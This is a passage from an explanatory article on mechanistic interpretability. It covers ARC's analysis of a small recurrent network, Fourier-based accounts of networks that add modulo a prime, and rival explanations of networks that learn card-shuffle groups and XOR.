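The identity ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b lets us write each of these in terms of maxima. P + Q is the largest number before x, so S becomes the largest number including x, minus x. The old value of P leaves out the number just before x, so R becomes the largest of all the other numbers, including x, minus x.

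T takes one more step to derive. S is the running maximum minus the latest number, so P + Q − S equals the latest number. Adding R cancels the subtraction in R, leaving a maximum that omits one number. T compares this maximum with the new x, and the omitted number is now two places before x. T therefore becomes the largest of all the numbers except that one, minus x.

On the sequence 2, 5, 3 the five neurons develop as follows:

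| Number read | P | Q | R | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

At the end, P is 5, the largest number when the 3 is left out. R plus the latest number is 3, the largest when the 5 is left out. T plus the latest number is 5, the largest when the 2 is left out.

ARC calls these quantities leave-one-out maxima. Removing a number from a sequence lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest. So for ten numbers, nine of the ten leave-one-out maxima equal the largest number, and the one that leaves out the largest equals the second-largest. The largest number is therefore the one whose removal lowers the maximum, and the second-largest is the number equal to that lower maximum.

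A neuron like T, but with T in place of R among its inputs, would leave out the number three places back, and another neuron could build on that one in the same way. ARC generalised this idea to build by hand a network with 22 hidden neurons that forms all ten leave-one-out maxima and is right 99 per cent of the time. Some of its errors may occur because the maxima can't go below zero, so they miss the second-largest number when it is negative. This happens when fewer than two of the ten numbers are positive, which is true of 11 out of 1,024 random sequences, or about 1 per cent.

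### What the 22-neuron machine leaves out

The 22-neuron machine does the same task more accurately than the trained network, and every part of it has a purpose. However, it doesn't explain the trained network, and ARC doesn't claim that it does.

The two machines can't match neuron for neuron, because one has 22 hidden neurons and the other has 16. ARC found counterparts for five of the 16. These were easy to identify because each has strong connections from only a few other neurons. Most of the other 11 are more densely connected, and ARC could not work out what they do. They may compute the remaining leave-one-out maxima in some mixed form, or they may do something else.

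Even the five are approximate, and ARC did not track how the approximations add up. A recurrent network uses the same weights at every step, so small deviations can accumulate. Suppose the weights that carry the maximum forward were 0.98 instead of 1. If the first number were 2 and the next eight were small, the stored maximum would have shrunk to about 1.7 when the tenth number arrived. A final 1.8 would then look like a new maximum. ARC reports that the error is more significant for more complex neurons, such as T, which depend on several others.

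The hand-built network's higher accuracy shows that it does not fully reproduce the trained network's behaviour. The trained network is wrong on 4.7 per cent of sequences and the hand-built one on about 1 per cent, so they must disagree on at least 3.7 per cent. At least three-quarters of the trained network's mistakes are therefore on sequences that the hand-built one gets right, so an engineer would learn very little from the hand-built network about when the trained one fails. There was a similar gap for the smallest network, but the analysis of its weights accounted for all of it.

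ARC expects that a solution would have to use symmetries to reduce the number of regions, then combine the region-by-region method with the search for meaningful neurons. It also expects that an algorithm would have to do most of this analysis. ARC published the network as a challenge to find a way to deduce its accuracy from the weights as efficiently as random testing can measure it. A good method should also work on five other networks of the same design that ARC trained from different random starting weights.

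### Readers' attempts

At least two readers of ARC's post on the forum LessWrong took up the challenge. One of them studied R, S, T and a fourth neuron that ARC had not described, number 8. The reader found that a simple formula approximates the weighted sum of previous activations that each of these four neurons receives:

a · (largest number so far) + b · (second-largest so far, or zero if it is negative)

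The coefficients a and b depend on the neuron and on how long ago the largest number appeared. The fit accounts for 99.2 per cent of the variation (R² = 0.992), though closer to 95 per cent for some subsets of the data.

The fit agrees with what ARC read off the weights. R receives P, the largest of the numbers before the latest one. If the latest number is the largest so far, P is the second-largest, so a should be 0 and b should be 1. Otherwise P is the largest, so a should be 1 and b should be 0. For neuron 8 there is only the fit, with no such derivation. The reader said that it was only partly clear how the weights produce this behaviour, that ten neurons remained unexamined, and that it was still unknown how the network tracks the second-largest number's position.

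The other reader, Keane, first set all the numbers in a sequence to zero except the two largest, which raised the network's accuracy to 100 per cent. The network's mistakes therefore depend on the other eight numbers, which don't affect the right answer but still disturb the hidden state. Keane also found that removing almost any neuron greatly reduces its accuracy, so the 11 unexplained neurons cannot be leftovers from training like the twenty minor neurons of the invented network in the previous section.

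Keane then looked at how the network stores a position. As the network reads further numbers, its hidden state moves along a spiral, and the output weights translate the angle it has reached into a position in the sequence. The spiral has much the same shape whether the largest number comes before or after the second-largest. To tell the two orders apart, the network adds an offset about a quarter as large, which raises the logit for the second-largest number's position and lowers the logit for the largest's. ARC's description of the 22-neuron machine includes no such rotation. If Keane is right, the trained network and the hand-built one may share their running maxima but compute the answer from them differently.

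Jacob Hilton of ARC asked in reply whether Keane could turn the argument into a mechanistic estimate of the network's accuracy. To do that, Keane would have to deduce the correlations from the weights, not just observe them while the network runs. Hilton thought Keane seemed to be getting close.

Keane next returned to regions. After a large number arrives, the pattern of active and inactive neurons is quite stable from one step to the next. Once the pattern is known, the remaining steps are plain weighted sums, which multiply together into a single matrix. Each of the 90 combinations of positions for the two largest numbers has its own matrix, and the matrices differ greatly depending on which of the two numbers comes first. If the largest number comes first, the matrix's largest eigenvalue (the factor by which it stretches certain directions) has a size between 0.76 and 1.05, so the state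 stays about the same size. If the largest number comes second, the eigenvalue's size is between 1.37 and 2.91, and the matrix amplifies part of the state.

This reduces an astronomical number of possible regions to 90 matrices. But the calculation takes only two numbers as input and treats the other eight as zero. The network makes no mistakes on such sequences, so the calculation can't account for the 4.7 per cent that the network gets wrong. To explain those errors, Keane would have to work out how the smaller numbers change the pattern of active neurons, and including them increases the number of regions again.

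Nobody appears to have published a solution since. In June 2026 an ARC researcher wrote in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (ARC, 2026) that the organisation's ideas for using the structure that training puts into a network were still half-baked. The researcher blamed this on not having "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand", and added that continued failure on toy examples would be a huge red flag. ARC has made more progress on networks with random weights, which have no learned structure. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports success on wide networks of this kind, and that June Hilton, Christiano and Wu (2026) opened a contest that also uses random networks, in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. The contest networks each have almost 590,000 weights, but a method that works on them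 may not work on the AlgZoo network, whose 432 weights were trained.

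## Formulas for networks that add modulo a prime

Adding two whole numbers a and b modulo p means dividing a + b by p and keeping the remainder. Hours on a clock work this way with p = 12, so three hours after 11 o'clock is 2 o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo the prime 113. The network has more than 200,000 weights, about 500 times as many as ARC's unexplained 432-parameter network, yet a formula with five terms accounts for most of what it computes. It helps that the task works the same way for every number, since adding 1 to a always moves the answer one place around the circle of remainders.

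The training set contained 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised these but did badly on the rest. It began to get nearly all the other pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the training set, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. Memorised answers would not have helped with unseen pairs, so Nanda and colleagues looked for a rule in the weights.

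### The Fourier formula

The rule they found gives each candidate answer c this logit:

logit(c) = sum over a few frequencies k of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The frequency k is the number of full cycles the cosine makes as c runs through all p numbers. The trained network also multiplies each cosine by its own constant. Every cosine equals 1 when c is the right answer, because a + b − c is then a multiple of p, and is smaller than 1 for any other c.

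The network computes this in three steps. With w short for 2πk/p, the embedding (the learned code for each number) turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), which are the coordinates of a point on a circle, and does the same for b. A trigonometric product then combines the two points into the point for their sum:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) · cos(wb) + cos(wa) · sin(wb)

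The readout compares that point with the point for each candidate c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) · cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) · sin(wc)

Since cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants for any given c, the readout is a plain weighted sum.

Take p = 7, a = 3 and b = 6. The sum is 9, so the right answer is 2. With k = 1, the embedding places 3 at (−0.90, 0.43) and 6 at (0.62, −0.78). The product gives (−0.22, 0.97), which is the point for 2. The table shows the scores of all seven candidates for k = 1 and for the two other frequencies:

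| c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

A single frequency is enough to give the right answer the highest score, but it leads its neighbours 1 and 3 by only 0.38. At the other two frequencies, different wrong answers score close to the right one, so in the sum of all three the right answer leads every other candidate by 3.5.

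For larger primes, a single frequency does much worse. With p = 113 and k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one. With k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two scores puts it well below the right answer. An answer that is off by 16 still scores 0.994 with k = 14 and 0.961 with k = 35, so a third frequency is needed to lower its total. Using all 56 frequencies would give the right answer a total of 56 and every other answer −0.5, as in the small example. Nanda and colleagues' network uses only five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

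The trigonometric product is the hard step because a sum with fixed weights can't multiply two inputs. An attention head can, because it multiplies each value by an attention weight that depends on the inputs. In this network, the attention weight on a is roughly one half plus a wave in a minus the same wave in b. The values are also waves, so multiplying them by these weights produces terms such as cos(wa) · cos(wb). Two of the four heads do this, while the other two mainly strengthen the embedding. The MLP then completes the product.

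### How much of the network the formula captures

Nanda and colleagues fitted the five constants and compared the formula with the network's logits for every combination of a, b and c, about 1.4 million. The formula explained 95 per cent of the variance in the logits.

The same five frequencies appear throughout the weights. The embedding has sizeable components at only six of the 56 frequencies, and the later layers make little use of the sixth. Ten waves, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, are enough to rebuild the matrix from neurons to logits with an error of less than 0.55 per cent of its size. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a short polynomial in the sines and cosines of one frequency explains more than 85 per cent of the activation's variance. When the researchers replaced those activations with the polynomials, the loss rose by 3 per cent and accuracy did not change.

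Ablations showed that the network relies on these waves. Removing the ten key directions from the neurons' output raised the loss from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability. Keeping only those directions halved the original loss. Four more networks, trained from other random starting weights, used the same method with three or four frequencies each.

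Match accuracy is not very informative here, because any correct method of adding would agree with a network that is almost always right. Replacing the network's logits with the formula's cut the loss by about 80 per cent. The 5 per cent of the variance that the formula misses therefore raises the network's loss, and the formula does not explain where that variance comes from.

Nanda and colleagues described the waves that enter the MLP and the waves that leave it, but did not derive from the weights how the ReLU neurons turn one into the other.

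### Gromov's closed-form weights

For a simpler network, one can write down all the weights in advance. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, did so for a network with one hidden layer and no attention, whose neurons square their input instead of applying ReLU. Every neuron has a separate weight for each possible value of a, of b and of c. For a neuron with frequency k, and again with w = 2πk/p, the weights are:

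weight for a: cos(wa + φ₁)

weight for b: cos(wb + φ₂)

weight to the logit for c: cos(wc + φ₁ + φ₂)

The phases φ₁ and φ₂ are angles that shift the waves sideways, and Gromov draws them at random for each neuron. The output phase must equal their sum.

To see why this works, let A, B and C stand for the three angles in brackets. Squaring the neuron's input gives:

(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½ cos 2A + ½ cos 2B + cos(A + B) + cos(A − B)

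Multiplying this by the output weight, cos C, produces nine waves. One of them is ½ cos(A + B − C), in which the phases cancel and leave ½ cos(w(a + b − c)), a term of the Fourier formula. The other eight keep a random phase. For example, A − B + C contains 2φ₁.

When we add up N neurons whose frequencies cover the whole range evenly, the useful waves line up at the right answer, where they total N/2, and cancel at the wrong ones. The unwanted waves are as likely to be negative as positive, so their total grows like a random walk and is typically about √N. With 100 neurons, the signal at the right answer is 50 and the noise is about 10; with 10,000 neurons, the signal is 5,000 and the noise is about 100. The relative error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Widening the network only repeats the existing frequencies with different phases.

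The construction also covers tasks such as a² + b² modulo p, because a² and b² can replace a and b in the weights. Networks also learn multiplication, for which Gromov had no formula. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) explains how a transformer multiplies modulo 113. Modulo a prime, every number except 0 is a power of one fixed number, and multiplying two powers adds their exponents. For example, modulo 7, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. The network's weights seem to use every frequency when the numbers are listed in the usual order, but they form a few clean waves when the numbers are listed by exponent, and the network is again doing addition.

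Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, object that Gromov showed only that each neuron's trained weights are roughly a single wave, which is compatible with algorithms other than the formula. This is a little harsh, since Gromov also plotted the phases and found that φ₁ + φ₂ minus the output phase clusters around zero, as the formula requires. But the trained networks differed from networks built from the formula with random phases. Their weights were noisier, and they reached perfect accuracy at smaller widths, because training can adjust the phases to cancel better than random ones do.

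Later measurements support the formula more strongly. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a network with 512 ReLU neurons to add modulo 23, and cosines fitted its weights almost perfectly. Their network uses the same weights for both inputs, so φ₁ and φ₂ are equal and the output phase should be twice the input phase, as it was for nearly every neuron. Within each frequency, the phases were spread almost evenly around the circle, which explains why the unwanted waves cancel so well. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports the sum rule for networks with separate weights for the two inputs. Both studies trained on every possible pair, which gives cleaner weights than training on 30 per cent of them, as Nanda and colleagues did. The pattern also seems to need many neurons. Memana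 (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, shows that a neuron trained on its own does not always settle on one frequency.

### Clocks and pizzas

Gromov's neurons multiply by squaring, and Nanda and colleagues' network multiplies with attention. A ReLU network without working attention can't multiply in either way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59. In some of them, they fixed the attention so that every head always weighted both inputs equally. These networks still learned the task, using a method nobody had described before.

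With equal shares, attention can only average the two points on the circle. On a clock face, the point halfway between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and doubling that angle gives their sum, 4. Zhong and colleagues call this the pizza algorithm because it divides the inside of the circle into slices. They call Nanda and colleagues' method the clock algorithm.

Averaging fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 on a clock face is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, but the sums are 8 and 10. For numbers that are nearly opposite, the midpoint is close to the centre and the signal is weak. The pizza logit therefore has an extra factor, one for each frequency:

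|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

In the example with 3 and 6 modulo 7, the two numbers are nearly opposite when k = 1, so the factor is 0.22, compared with 0.90 for k = 2 and 0.62 for k = 3. Over the three frequencies, the right answer scores 1.75 instead of 3, and the best wrong answers, 5 and 6, score 0.22 instead of −0.5. The right answer still scores highest, but its lead shrinks from 3.5 to 1.5. For 1 + 1, all three factors are 1, so the scores don't change. Using several frequencies therefore helps a pizza network in a second way, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

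Zhong and colleagues tested this by reducing a network with fixed attention to one circle at a time. The pizza formula then explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the logits, and the clock formula about 75 per cent. With its two strongest components, which form one circle, the network got 32.8 per cent of pairs right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b. With three circles it reached 91.4 per cent. A network with ordinary attention showed no such dependence on a − b. They also trained networks with partly fixed attention. Weak attention led to pizzas and strong attention to clocks, and wider networks needed stronger attention to form clocks.

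A good fit to the logits is weak evidence for either the clock formula or the pizza formula. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) calculates that clock-type terms explain 81 per cent of the variance in logits made from the pizza formula, and vice versa.

Many networks fit neither description. Only 34 per cent of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer transformers had cleanly circular embeddings, and the share fell to about 6 to 12 per cent for transformers with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a twisted curve in three dimensions. Zhong and colleagues left these for later study.

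### The ReLU layer as a numerical integral

In a pizza network, the neurons have to double an angle, because averaging the two points gives the angle w(a + b)/2 and the readout needs w(a + b). Zhong and colleagues ran the network on every input and confirmed that the doubling happens. Yip and colleagues studied how the neurons do it in the same kind of network, with fixed attention, 512 ReLU neurons and p = 59.

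They found that each neuron mostly handles one frequency and that its output phase is almost exactly twice its input phase. Apart from a factor for the neuron's size and the pizza factor, a neuron with phase φ therefore adds this much to the logit for c:

ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ)

The neurons of one frequency all compute this expression, each at its own φ, and the phases cover the whole circle. Adding them up is like estimating the area under a curve with narrow rectangles, where each neuron supplies the height of one rectangle. With infinitely many neurons, the sum would become an integral:

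∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)), for φ from −π to π

The right-hand side is the Fourier formula again. To derive it, write θ for w(a + b)/2 + φ. The second cosine becomes cos(2θ − w(a + b − c)), which splits into a cosine part and a sine part. ReLU(cos θ) is the same for θ and −θ, so the sine part integrates to zero. This leaves cos(w(a + b − c)) times the integral of cos θ · cos 2θ from −π/2 to π/2, which equals ⅔.

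A real network has to make do with finitely many neurons. Suppose it had 12, with phases 30 degrees apart, and take a = b = c = 0, for which the exact value is 0.667:

| Phase | ReLU(cos φ) | cos 2φ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 30° and −30° | 0.866 | 0.5 | 0.433 each |
| 60° and −60° | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 each |
| the other seven | 0 | any | 0 |

The products add up to 1.366. Multiplying by π/6, the width of each rectangle, gives 0.715, which is 7 per cent too high. With 24 neurons, the same calculation gives 0.678, an error of less than 2 per cent. The trained network has more than 100 neurons for a typical frequency, but they are unevenly spaced. Yip and colleagues measured errors of 3 to 5 per cent over all inputs.

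They then asked how much of this they could prove without running the inputs, as in other work on compact proofs. They split ReLU(x) into x/2 and |x|/2. The x/2 half is linear, so a small table describes it exactly. For the |x|/2 half, the height of the curve changes by at most 2 per radian of φ, so at a distance d from a neuron's phase, the top of its rectangle is at most 2d away from the curve. Adding up these worst cases over all the rectangles, plus a term for output phases that are not exactly double, bounds the total error. This bound depends only on the weights, so it holds for every a, b and c.

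| Frequency | Measured error | Proved limit |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

(Both columns are fractions of the average size of the exact integral.)

The proof takes little computation. Running all 3,481 pairs through one of the layer's weight matrices, which has 65,536 weights, takes about 228 million multiplications, and this number grows with the square of p. The time needed to compute the limit grows only in proportion to the number of weights or, once the phases are known, to the number of neurons plus p. Any limit below 1 shows that the integral carries real information about the layer. However, the limits are more than ten times the measured errors, and they apply to the layer's output, not to the network's accuracy. Yip and colleagues say the limits are so loose because crowded phases in one part of the circle partly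 make up for sparse ones next to it, and they did not find an efficient way to account for this.

The account holds for most networks of this kind. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks, and in 100 of them, every neuron's input and output had the same main frequency. The measured errors were below 0.1 for 82 per cent of the frequencies in those 100 networks.

One result did not fit at first. The clock formula explained 98 per cent of the variance in this network's logits and the pizza formula only 86 per cent, although the network has no attention to multiply with. The cause is a second, weaker wave in each neuron, usually at twice the main frequency. Yip and colleagues derived its effect on the logits:

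−(π/2) · cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c))

When a and b are nearly opposite, cos(w(a − b)) is close to −1, so this term supports the right answer where the pizza factor is close to zero. The sum of the two is closer to the clock formula. For the |x|/2 half of ReLU alone, Yip and colleagues found that the pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance and the clock formula 85 per cent.

### One algorithm or several

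Recurrent networks also add using waves. In *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, Rangamani (2025) trained one with 256 hidden neurons on addition modulo 113 and found six frequencies. At the end of the sequence, the hidden state contains cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) with errors of 0.3 to 1.7 per cent. Accuracy stayed above 99 per cent when any one frequency was removed, but fell to 28 per cent when four were. This describes what the hidden state contains but not how the recurrent weights multiply the waves, although Rangamani calls the description complete.

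McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that all these networks carry out one abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem lets one find a number from its remainders. If a number below 15 leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 4 when divided by 5, it must be 14. Each remainder limits the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, called a coset, and 14 is the only number below 15 in both sets.

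A wave can pick out a set of numbers even when the modulus is prime and has no smaller factors to divide by. In the table for 3 + 6 modulo 7, the scores for k = 1 are positive only for 1, 2 and 3. For k = 2 they are positive only for 2, 5 and 6, and for k = 3 only for 0, 2 and 4. Only 2 is in all three sets. McCracken and colleagues call such sets approximate cosets. They prove that if a first-layer neuron's weights are single waves, the neuron is active only on sets of this kind.

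They also prove that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. Their inequality implies that, for a modulus of 113, four random frequencies have at least a 50 per cent chance of keeping the right answer ahead of every other by more than 0.4. For a modulus near a million, twelve are enough for a lead of more than 1.2. This agrees with the small number of frequencies that researchers find in transformers. In MLPs and transformers with up to four layers, replacing first-layer neurons with single waves usually left accuracy at 100 per cent. When the modulus was 66, networks tended to use frequencies that share a factor with it, for which the cosets are exact.

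Networks with one hidden layer and no learned embedding use all the available frequencies, but adding an embedding or a second layer makes them use only a few. McCracken and colleagues don't know why this happens or how many neurons each frequency needs. They conjecture that approximate cosets also explain networks that learn other kinds of group multiplication, where researchers have disagreed about what a single network does.

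Clocks and pizzas are two ways of implementing the shared algorithm. McCracken and colleagues compare it to a search procedure that programmers can write with different data structures. This generality makes it useful for predicting features of a new network, such as roughly how many frequencies it will have. But it can't replace the more detailed formulas, because it leaves out the pizza factor, which an engineer would need to work out which pairs a network is most likely to get wrong.

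In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), who include some of the same researchers, went further and concluded that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise in practice. They examined hundreds of trained networks, as well as a clock and a pizza that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both of the published networks, the two coordinates of the midpoint accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in what the neurons of one frequency receive. The supposed clock therefore averages its inputs, as a pizza does.

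*Grokking Can Be Steered* seems to suggest the opposite. It applied one of Zhong and colleagues' tests, which measures how much the right answer's logit varies for reasons other than the difference between a and b. Zhong and colleagues' clock had scored 0.85 and their pizza 0.17. The networks in the new study scored between 0.976 and 0.990, more clock-like than the original clock. However, the test measures the logits, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined the input to the neurons. The two had already differed in Yip and colleagues' network, where midpoints went into the neurons and nearly clock-like logits came out.

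## Rival explanations of the same network

The clock and the pizza began as explanations of different networks. It is harder when two teams give different explanations of the same kind of network trained on the same task. This happened with networks that learn to combine shuffles of a few cards, and the dispute raised the question of whether a network has a single correct explicit substitute.

### Combining shuffles

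Three cards are stacked in the order A, B, C. One shuffle swaps the top two cards, and another moves the top card to the bottom. Swapping first gives B, A, C and then A, C, B. Moving the top card first gives B, C, A and then C, B, A, so the order of the shuffles matters, unlike the order of numbers in addition. The six possible shuffles of three cards form a group, which means that doing any two in a row is the same as doing one of the six, one of them changes nothing, and each can be undone by one of the six.

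Five cards have 120 shuffles. The network receives two of them, x and y, and has to choose the single shuffle that has the same effect as y followed by x, written xy. The inputs are only labels, so nothing tells the network that they have to do with cards. It has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and gives each candidate z this logit:

logit(z) = bias(z) + sum over all neurons of out(z) · ReLU(left(x) + right(y))

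Each neuron has three lists of 120 numbers, called left, right and out. An explanation has to account for these numbers and show why the logit is highest when z is xy.

### Matrices or cosets

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) argued that the networks multiply matrices. A shuffle can be written as a 5 × 5 matrix with a 1 in row i and column j whenever it moves the card in place j to place i, and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying two such matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. The trace of a shuffle's matrix, which is the sum of its diagonal entries, is the number of cards that stay where they are. One can therefore check a candidate z by undoing it, carrying out y and then x, and taking the trace of the combined shuffle's matrix. The trace is 5 if z is right, because every card returns to its place, and at most 3 otherwise.

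The networks often use a smaller 4 × 4 version, whose trace is always one lower. Many also use the sign, a 1 × 1 matrix that is 1 for shuffles made of an even number of swaps and −1 for the others. According to Chughtai and colleagues, the first weights look up the matrices for x and y, the ReLU neurons multiply them, and the output weights take the trace. The Fourier formula for modular addition is a special case in which the matrices are 2 × 2 rotations. The matrix for a rotates by the angle wa, multiplying two rotations adds their angles, and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)).

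In the network the researchers studied most closely, the traces of the sign and the 4 × 4 matrices explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the logits. The entries of these matrices accounted for nearly all of the input weights. The researchers could also recover the 4 × 4 matrix of xy almost exactly from the neurons' activations. Deleting the directions that carried it raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. However, the researchers did not work out how ReLU neurons multiply matrices larger than 1 × 1.

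Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment and found no matrix multiplication except for the sign. They describe neurons that test where a particular card ends up. Suppose y moves the last card to place m, and x then moves the card in place k to the top. The last card ends up on top only if m equals k. In one of their examples, the neuron's weight for y is 2m − 6 and its weight for x is 6 − 2k, so the two add up to 2(m − k):

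| y moves the last card to place | x moves to the top the card in place | Sum | Activation | Last card on top? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | no |
| 2 | 4 | −4 | 0 | no |

A positive activation means the last card is not on top. In the third row, the activation is zero even though the last card is not on top, so the network needs other neurons to cover such cases. With five cards and five places, there are 25 such tests, and their results together identify the shuffle.

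The neuron's weight for x depends only on k, so it is the same for all 24 shuffles that move the card in place k to the top. These shuffles form a coset of a subgroup (a smaller group within the group), here the 24 shuffles that leave the top card on top. Stander and colleagues trained 228 networks on shuffles of five or six cards and found that in most neurons, the weights hardly varied within each coset of some subgroup. Removing the neurons without this pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 five-card networks.

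They also tested the coset account's predictions by altering the networks. Changing the sign of the weights for x alone reduced accuracy to zero, because the two weights no longer cancelled when they should, but changing both signs did no harm. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which would give 4 instead of 0 in the third row, reduced the loss from about two millionths to less than a trillionth.

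Both accounts predict nearly the same logits, so comparing logits could not settle the dispute. Apart from a constant, the trace equals the number of cards that xy and z send to the same place. This is also the number of cosets of the form "card j goes to place i" that contain both xy and z.

### A joint account and its accuracy bounds

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded that both teams had described the weights of single neurons correctly but had missed how the neurons work together. The matrix account treats the ReLU step as a black box. The coset account requires the weights to cancel in the right cases, but many different sets of weights would do that, including some that also leave the sum close to zero in the wrong cases. It also explains little about the output weights and nothing about the bias.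 When Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' alterations on a network for which the coset account cannot hold, they got similar results. The alterations could have refuted the coset account, so passing them supports it, but only weakly.

The missing structure is geometric. One can picture the shuffles of three cards as the rotations and reflections of a triangle, with one place in the pile at each corner. For four cards the shape is a tetrahedron, and for five it is the equivalent shape in four dimensions, whose corners the 4 × 4 matrices move around. The network measures the positions of the five corners along one direction. This gives five numbers that add up to zero, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. With p₁ to p₅ for these numbers, the neuron that tests whether the card in place j ends up in place i has the activation

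ReLU(p_k − p_m)

where y moves the card in place j to place m, and x moves the card in place k to place i. For the last card and the top place, this is the neuron in the table. Apart from an overall scale, its output weight is −1 for every candidate that moves the card in place j to place i, and ¼ for all other candidates.

With these weights, the right answer always has the highest logit. For any x and y, the 25 neurons cover every combination of k and m once, so their activations always add up to the sum of all positive differences between the five numbers, which is 40. An active neuron rules out its move, so the right answer never includes that move and receives ¼ per unit of activation, or 10 in total. A wrong answer includes at least one move that an active neuron has ruled out. It receives −1 instead of ¼ for each unit of that neuron's activation, and since the smallest positive activation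 is 2, its logit is at least 2.5 lower. The absolute value helped because it makes the neurons active in both directions, which doubles every gap between the right answer and a wrong one.

The joint account also explains a finding by Chughtai and colleagues that networks learn one kind of 4 × 4 matrix far more often than another. Wu and colleagues point out that the more common kind moves a set of five points around and needs 25 neurons, while the other needs at least ten points and 100 neurons.

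To compare the accounts, they turned them into guarantees of accuracy that take less computing than trying every input. Their program builds an idealised network that follows an account exactly, and calculates the right answer's lead over the other answers. It then uses the weights to work out how much the trained network's logits can differ from the idealised ones. Wherever the lead is greater than this possible difference, the trained network must be right. Under the joint account, the lead is the same for all 14,400 pairs of shuffles, so the program can find it by running the idealised network once.

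Wu and colleagues tried this on 100 networks. Running every pair through each network took 2.20 seconds on average and confirmed 100 per cent accuracy. The program based on the joint account took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed an average accuracy of 50.4 per cent, with close to 100 per cent for about half of the networks and nothing for most of the rest. The program based on cosets guaranteed 0 per cent for all 100, and the matrix account did not lead to a useful guarantee either.

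Many of the failures have a visible cause. In 45 of the networks, the direction differed from neuron to neuron, or some pairs of corners had no neuron. The average guarantee for the other 55 was 91.7 per cent. A low guarantee is weak evidence against an account, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, because whoever translates the account into a program may make the program too pessimistic. The high guarantees are much stronger evidence, but only about half of the networks have them.

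### Thousands of explanations for one network

The dispute over shuffles arose because both accounts were incomplete, but several complete explanations of one network could also pass the usual tests and contradict one another. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) looked for such cases in networks small enough to search thoroughly. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in many ways, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a". An explanation had to specify which gates the network used and which neurons carried their values.

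Researchers usually search for such explanations in one of two ways, and Méloux and colleagues tried both:

- They started from circuits, listing every part of the network that still computed XOR when they removed everything else. There were 85. For each circuit, they then looked for logic gates that fitted the activations of its neurons, and found 535.8 sets of gates on average, or 45,543 explanations in all.
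- They started from algorithms, taking two ways of building XOR and looking for neurons that could carry the intermediate values. To test a match, they overwrote those neurons with their activations from another input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with 159 different assignments to neurons.

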